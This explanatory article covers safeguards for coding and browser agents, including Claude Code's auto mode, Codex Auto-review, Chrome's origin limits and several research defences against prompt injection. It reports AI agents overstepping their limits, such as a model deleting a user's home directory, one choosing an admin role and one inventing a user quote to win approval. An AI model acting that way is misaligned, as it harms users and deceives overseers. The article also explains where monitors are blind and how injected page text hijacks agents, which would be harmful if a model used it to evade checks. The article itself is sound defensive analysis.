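People ignored such requests long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions a program requested at installation. It adds that agents make the problem worse, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. Of the 290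 reports of file damage that the paper analyses, the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared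 with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after adjusting for agent use. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of a link between reviewing code and reviewing actions.

Repeated approval can come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver as well as from growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions. A tool that offers "always allow" after the tenth click may therefore get permanent permission from a user who is only tired.

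*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same agent. One asks the user to approve five actions, and the other asks about hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the user is clicking without reading and approves a malicious one too. The guard that asks more often looks stricter but can be less safe.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described auto mode's design on 25 March 2026. With later changes, an action goes through these steps:

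1. Claude Code lets some actions run without consulting the classifier. They include reading and searching files, actions that the user's own rules allow, and most edits to files in the project, which a developer can reverse with version control. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.

2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It gives a one-word answer, without any reasoning, and its instructions are to block if in doubt.

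3. If the filter objects, a slower check looks at the same information and reasons about it before deciding. It considers what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it.

4. If the slower check also objects, the action doesn't run. Claude learns why, usually as the name of the rule it broke, and has instructions to find a safer method instead of a way around the block.

5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

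The last step needs a user. In March, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end when it reached the limit. But according to the current manual, Claude Code refuses the action and lets Claude continue, so an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous gets more attempts.

The classifier receives what the user wrote, most of the actions Claude has taken and the project's standing instructions for Claude. Claude Code removes Claude's own messages from this input, because an agent could otherwise argue that a deletion is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. The precaution is sensible, since Fable 5.1 invented a quotation from its user to get a deletion approved. Claude Code also removes the contents of files and web pages, so that instructions planted there can't reach the classifier.

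Without this material, if Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID Claude looked up from one it made up. But when Anthropic added the material back, the classifier got worse at detecting overeager actions. Given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

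Claude still has to read the web pages. If auto mode's probes find something suspicious in them, they add a warning but leave the text in place. An attacker therefore has to get past the probes and mislead Claude into choosing an action that looks legitimate to a classifier that doesn't see the page.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that break them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and a limit can disappear with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must stay in force.

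### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both checks together in March:

| Test | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cut the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40 but roughly tripled the misses. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because constant interruptions lead people to turn the checks off, a worry that seems realistic given its other figures.

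The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use because it comes from actions Claude tried to take. It is also the least precise, since it represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but gave the user's words too much weight. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

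Vaguer requests produced far more misses in an independent test the following month. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

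Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Their result shows how much the rate depends on the mix of tasks. The commands in the tester study were "clearly dangerous" and should have been easier for the classifier to catch, but it still let 11% through.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, to look for weaknesses. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the share of all attacks missed, seen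 and unseen, fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples. The 7% is harder to interpret because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates of its own and focuses more on unsettled questions, including what counts as authorisation when a task runs for days. Another is whether a monitor should block a risky change as the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it.

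Auto mode has also stopped some serious mistakes inside Anthropic. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When a user asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked all three actions, but Anthropic doesn't say how many comparable ones got through.

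### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

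Unlike the experiment, the field comparison covers real projects, but it is much weaker evidence that auto mode is safer because users chose their own mode. In the experiment, testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic advises users to review production changes by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can destroy a database.

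The percentages also don't account for how often Anthropic's systems flag each kind of session. If 100,000 manual sessions produced 1,000 flags and 100,000 auto mode sessions produced 3,000, the published rates would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. These counts are invented, but Anthropic's published figures don't rule them out.

### How far the experiment carries

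Anthropic designed the study and had a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, as it reports that companies using its auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But the gap between human and automated review is so large that bias in the study's details is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if testers had blocked commands at three times their actual rate, they would have stopped about 41% of them.

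It matters more that the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own customer data is at risk may read more closely, but some may still not read closely enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Repeating the experiment with developers working on their own projects would resolve much of this uncertainty.

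*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people did far better. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the seven. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, though. Yan's prompts used plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and excessive actions were common enough to keep people alert, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one among dozens. The excessive actions were also milder, such as an unrequested call to an airport.

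In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven excessive actions, plus three that the task required. Participants then blocked only 53.9% of the excessive ones. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but would also have wrongly refused the three required actions. Auto mode works more like that, since it blocks the action and asks the user only after repeated refusals. Yan also let a third group write standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask", then approved most of what the assistant asked for, and blocked even less.

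The commands in Anthropic's study also weren't browser scripts, which are often harder to judge from their text. An agent might propose this one:

```
() => document.querySelector("#confirm").click()
```

The same script could click a button that closes a cookie notice on one page and deletes a customer's account on another. The classifier receives the user's request and the addresses Claude has opened, but Claude Code normally withholds the page's contents from it. A person looking at the browser window could read the button. People might therefore compare better with the classifier on browser actions than on shell commands, provided they look at the window, but nobody seems to have measured this.

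### When a person should still decide

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people behave over a session full of prompts, not how well an attentive engineer judges one important change.

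Most of the classifier's misses came from misreading what the user had agreed to, and users have an advantage there because they know what they meant. They also seem willing to object when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users still make certain decisions themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several of them for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Because Anthropic picked these customers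 to promote the product, their reservations are more credible than their praise.

Developers can get a similar arrangement without leaving auto mode. An "ask" rule forces a prompt for a chosen action, such as pushing code to a shared repository, while the classifier handles the rest, so the user sees a few prompts that matter. Wu and colleagues found that developers who read diffs, the line-by-line view of what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This suggests that people also need something concrete to inspect.

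### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox, where it can normally edit the project and run commands but can't use the network. Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond such limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

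The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads relevant tool outputs and the messages the main agent has shown to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself. This access should let it tell where "job abc123" came from, but could also let a malicious page mislead it directly.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
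|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most, apart from reads, project edits and actions the user's rules allow | Only those that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| Sees the agent's messages | No | Yes |
| Sees page contents and command output | Normally no | Yes, where relevant |
| After three refusals in a row | Returns to approval prompts | Interrupts the agent's current turn |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

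OpenAI wrote its test cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions, so the last row doesn't show that Auto-review is better. Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but the figure drops to 90.2% when OpenAI includes other kinds, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that many of the extra misses weren't serious.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can let low- and medium-risk actions proceed, requires sufficient authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. On 5 August, OpenAI tightened the defaults for models with strong hacking skills, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026).

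This design relies heavily on the sandbox, which offers less protection in a browser. A sandbox can stop a command from deleting files outside the project, but it can't stop a click from deleting an email on a server. In the browser, Auto-review checks requests to open a new website. OpenAI doesn't list individual clicks or scripts on an approved site among the actions that trigger a review, so they may go unreviewed. Auto mode does review browser actions one at a time.

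Running an agent with neither a sandbox nor automated review is riskier. In July OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the deletions happened most often when full access was on and both the sandbox and Auto-review were off. The model had tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

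### Replies from outside

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode in small trials later that month.

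In *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Pik (2026) reached a similar view of the March version, calling the classifier almost certainly better than the human it replaces but describing that as "a low bar". The classifier could give the same action a different verdict on a second try, so Pik wants fixed rules and a log of agents' actions alongside it. Pik's company sells security controls for coding agents and would profit if companies agreed, but OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

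Willison still worries about an attack in which every step looks normal. A project's instructions might tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper might steal the developer's data. The user asked for the tests, and developers run such helpers all the time, so he doesn't see how a classifier could reliably flag the attack.

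## Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may reach

Keeping an agent away from a site can prevent harm without relying on a classifier, like the one in auto mode, to recognise harmful actions. For example, an agent that can't open the user's mail can't leak it. Google designed such limits for its Gemini agent in Chrome. Parker (2025) described them in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* on 8 December 2025, when the agent was still a preview.

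### Why the same-origin policy isn't enough

The same-origin policy restricts each site's scripts, but an agent can still carry what it reads on one site to another. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* compared the resulting attacks with cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. Websites and browsers took years to develop good defences against both kinds of attack, and an agent that reuses the user's cookies can bring similar problems back.

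Trail of Bits divides the agent's surroundings into four zones: the chat, including the agent's working memory; the servers of the company that runs the model; each website the user visits; and the rest of the internet. It then looks at how data moves between them:

- Untrusted text enters the chat.
- Private data from a signed-in site enters the chat.
- Data from the chat changes something on a site, such as which account the user is signed in to.
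- Data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

Untrusted text alone can make an agent repeat a falsehood. If the agent can also send requests, an attacker can get the contents of the chat. An agent that can also read private data from signed-in sites has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In one Trail of Bits test, a direct message on Instagram led an agent to leak the user's contact names or parts of their messages. In another, a page made the agent sign the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information without noticing the switch. Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers it tested, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so the results don't show whether Gemini in Chrome had these flaws.

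Its proposed remedy is a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed origin if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more.

This rule is easy to enforce and doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but it would prevent many ordinary tasks. An agent that had read a recipe could send requests only to the recipe site, so it couldn't add the ingredients to a basket on a supermarket's site. Google's design allows information to move between sites but tries to confine it to the sites the task needs.

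### The layers of the design

Gemini's planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. Parker accepts that reading pages makes the model vulnerable to prompt injection, so most of the safeguards are outside the model.

Origin sets limit which sites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function that receives no web content selects the relevant origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and can read, click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the model anything from other origins, including advertisements that load in their own frames. If the agent or a page starts to navigate to a new origin, a model checks whether the move is relevant to the task.

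**The User Alignment Critic** is a separate Gemini model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, so a malicious page can't send it instructions directly. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated rejections.

**The address check** applies when the model writes a web address itself. A model could leak a secret by opening an address that contains it, so Chrome allows only addresses that are already known and public. Chrome uses a fixed rule for this check rather than a model.

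Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with Google Password Manager, which doesn't show the password to the model. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action. That wording is weaker than for the other confirmations, presumably because software has to work out which button completes a purchase.

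Chrome also runs a classifier that looks for prompt injection on every page the agent sees.

### An invented example: a recipe, a basket and an open mailbox

Parker mentions an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user asks Gemini to do this for a cake recipe while their webmail is open in another tab. A comment under the recipe contains a prompt injection, and the classifier misses it.

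In the full design, the recipe site should be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. The mail site should be in neither set. The hijacked agent might then try the following:

| Attempted action | Layer that should stop it |
|---|---|
| Read the user's email | Origin sets, because the mail site has nothing to do with the task |
| Post the user's home address under the recipe | Origin sets, because the recipe site is read-only |
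| Open an attacker's web address with the home address added to it | The address check, and the relevance check on new origins |
| Change the delivery address at the supermarket | The critic, because the user asked only for ingredients |
| Place the order | A confirmation |
| Choose an expensive vanilla that the comment recommends | Probably none |

The design's main strength is that the first two attempts fail even if the attacker fully controls the agent, provided the gating function chose the right sites. The gating function has to make one fairly simple judgement about each site, based on the user's request and without reading the comment.

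The delivery address is harder to protect. The agent needs write access to the supermarket's site to fill the basket, and the same permission covers the account settings. Only the critic, and possibly a confirmation, can then stop an unwanted change to the address. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes, but if it amounts to "click Save on the supermarket's site", the critic has little information for judging the action.

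The user could also weaken the separation by sharing the mail tab with Gemini, for example to ask about a delivery slot. The planning model may use pages the user has shared, so text from an email could end up in a note to the supermarket's driver.

### What Google built first, and what came later

Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set of sites, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before tuning them.

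It isn't clear whether the first version let the agent read sites outside the set. If it did, the agent could have read the email. If it didn't, the recipe site would have had to be in the set, and the agent could have posted the home address there because it could write to any site in the set. These are the two attempts that the full design stops most reliably.

Google launched the agent as "auto browse" on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). It can identify the items in a picture, find similar ones and add them to a cart while staying within a budget, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*.

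Most of the later announcements have extended what Google's agents can do. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reports that Gemini Spark, another Google agent, gained permission-based access in July to the accounts a user is signed in to in Chrome. By October, auto browse could build grocery orders for subscribers in India, on phones as well as computers, according to Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*. Users still have to approve sensitive actions in both Gemini Spark and auto browse.

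Google Cloud now describes the critic and the origin limits as part of auto browse, and says the agent may use only origins "strictly relevant" to the task. There seems to be no public confirmation that Chrome now also tracks the read-only set.

Google tests the defences with automated attacks and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches, but Parker gives no attack success rates. Without them, nobody outside Google can tell how Chrome's agent compares with Claude in the browser. Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, calls the agent experimental and tells users they are responsible for what it does.

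### Tighter limits from researchers

As the supermarket example shows, the main weakness of origin sets is that each permission covers a whole site. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls Chrome's two sets coarse and proposes checking each request the browser sends. Requests are easier to check than clicks because a request to place an order has a fixed meaning on the shop's server, while the effect of a click depends on what is at that position on the screen.

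In ceLLMate, a website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests the site accepts and what each one does. A model picks the permissions the user's task needs, without seeing any web pages, and the user confirms them. If the task is to buy a cake, the agent could add items to the basket but not change the delivery address. Permissions can also carry conditions, such as allowing only one order of no more than $50.

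ceLLMate depends on websites to write the sitemaps and keep them up to date, and on the model to choose the right permissions. The three models tested did so in over 94% of test tasks, but when a shopping task also needed a value such as a price limit, they got everything right only 81% to 97% of the time. A permitted request can still do harm. For example, ceLLMate doesn't check the content of comments that the agent is allowed to post.

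Another approach is to control what the agent reads. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled blanks. If the agent needs information hidden by a blank, it queries a second, isolated model, which can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can make that model return a wrong answer, but can't use it to pass an instruction to the agent.

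The defence would remove the recipe comment. It would also remove the ingredients if a member of the public had posted the recipe, because a list of ingredients is free text. Nikolić and colleagues let the agent request free text if the user approves it first. With that exception, agents completed as many tasks on GitLab, a site for managing code, as they did without the defence.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) restricts both what the agent reads and what it can press. A model decides whether the task needs each button, seeing only the button and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. Buttons the task doesn't need stop working for the agent, so it couldn't use the supermarket's account settings.

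Both defences depend on identifying the untrusted parts of a page, which is hard. When Nikolić and colleagues had a model label the regions from the page's structure alone, it missed about 7% of the types of untrusted element on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab, though none on Reddit. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) notes that a single wrong label raised the attack success rate against masking from 0% to 6%.

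Iqbal also finds that Chrome leaves a gap by hiding only frames from unrelated origins. Many advertisers and other outside companies run scripts that write directly into the main page, and the browser treats whatever they write as the site's own. On 1,270 real web pages, this misattributed 58.7% of the elements that outside scripts had created or changed. An advertisement on the recipe site could therefore reach Gemini even if Chrome hid every advertising frame.

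Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element. It then shows the model one element at a time and lets it act only on that element. When the model reads a comment telling it to press a button elsewhere, it can't act on that button. INTACT also asks the user before acting on anything from an outside company.

It has a weakness too, because it trusts whatever the site itself delivers. That would normally include readers' comments, so the agent might follow a link in a comment without asking. The agent also can't compare elements, for example to find the cheapest flour. Planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, though Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.

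Irshad and colleagues propose approval cards that appear just before the agent submits something. Each card shows the user the real recipient and amount, and the browser checks both again as the request goes out. If a page swaps the payee after the user clicks Approve, the browser cancels the payment.

The five designs offer different guarantees, and the studies measured their costs in different ways:

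| Design | What it guarantees, if its assumptions hold | Attacks | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate (Meng and colleagues) | The agent can send only requests that the policy allows | Blocked all 12 scripted attacks | Completion not measured; pages took 7–15% longer |
| Content masking (Nikolić and colleagues) | Text in masked regions can't give the agent instructions | None succeeded | Little or no loss on ten test sites; some loss on GitLab without approved text |
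| Prismata (Villa and Tan) | Text can't unlock a button unless it encloses that button | Success fell from 85.5% to 0.7% | Completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6% |
| INTACT (Iqbal) | One element's text can't direct an action on another | 12.8% got past the planner, at most as requests for consent, against 73.1% for an ordinary planner | Lost functionality on 3.7% of tasks |
| Approval cards (Irshad and colleagues) | The recipient and amount sent match what the user approved | Success fell from 78% to 0% | Completion fell from 80% to 78% |

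Some of the losses are larger than they seem. Prismata's agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks to begin with, so a drop of 3.3 percentage points means it lost about one in nine of its successes. Iqbal's 3.7% comes from a model's comparison of written plans that no agent carried out.

The attack figures also need some caution. Meng and colleagues' scripts tried only actions that the policy prohibited, so they tested whether the enforcement works but not whether an attacker could misuse a permitted action. No attacks succeeded with the approval cards, but that result depends on a simulated user who refuses every action the card marks as risky. An ordinary confirmation, whose wording the page could influence, hardly helped, and 72% of attacks still succeeded. That is good evidence for showing people the real action. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands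 they saw, and real users might do the same with an accurate card.

### When one call contains many actions

All these designs are for agents that mostly click and type. A coding agent with a script tool could add twelve ingredients to the basket in a single call, with one request for each, and the same script could send another request to change the delivery address.

A critic that sees only "run a script on the supermarket's site" can't tell the difference. If it read the script, it would no longer be isolated from the page, because the model that wrote the script has also read the recipe comment, and the attacker may have influenced the code. That isolation was the reason for giving the critic only metadata.

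Villa and Tan state that their security argument requires every action to name one element on the page, and that it fails if the agent can run arbitrary JavaScript. INTACT likewise allows only clicks, typing and selections. The approval cards take their details from the form behind a button, but a script can send a request without either.

Checking requests works much better for scripts. A system like ceLLMate could allow the requests for the twelve ingredients and refuse the one for the new address, whatever order they came in. It would still need changes, because Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't use developer tools. Their price limit, for instance, can read the total from the page, and a script could change that total before placing the order. It would be safer to check the price on the shop's server, as Hossen's design does.

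Origin limits would also still offer some protection. Chrome could refuse to run an agent's scripts in the mail tab, and the same-origin policy would stop a script on the supermarket's site from reading the mail. But scripts can send data to other origins without reading the reply, so Chrome would have to check those requests as well as the addresses the model asks to open. Letting scripts run on a site that the agent may read but not act on would be harder, because even reading a property can trigger a request. The simplest rule would be to allow scripts only on sites where the agent may also act, and to accept that a script there can do anything the user's account allows.

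That is usually acceptable for a developer testing a shop on their own machine. On the live supermarket site, an agent that clicks through twelve products is slower but much easier to supervise.

### Agents that connect through DevTools

Chrome's safeguards almost certainly don't apply to Claude Code, Codex or any other outside agent that connects through DevTools. Parker describes them only for Gemini's agent, where they check the plans of Google's own model before Chrome carries them out. An outside agent does its own planning and sends finished commands to the browser. Google's instructions for such agents mention the consent dialog and the banner, but no critic, origin sets or purchase confirmations. Google doesn't seem to have said explicitly that the safeguards exclude outside agents.

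Chrome could therefore restrict Gemini more tightly than a coding agent doing the same task. The full design would keep Gemini out of the mail tab while it filled the basket, but a coding agent connected to the running browser could also reach the mail after the developer clicked Allow once.

The developer can recreate part of the protection with the list of allowed addresses in Google's server. But the list can't be used to make the recipe site read-only or to require a person's approval before the agent places the order.
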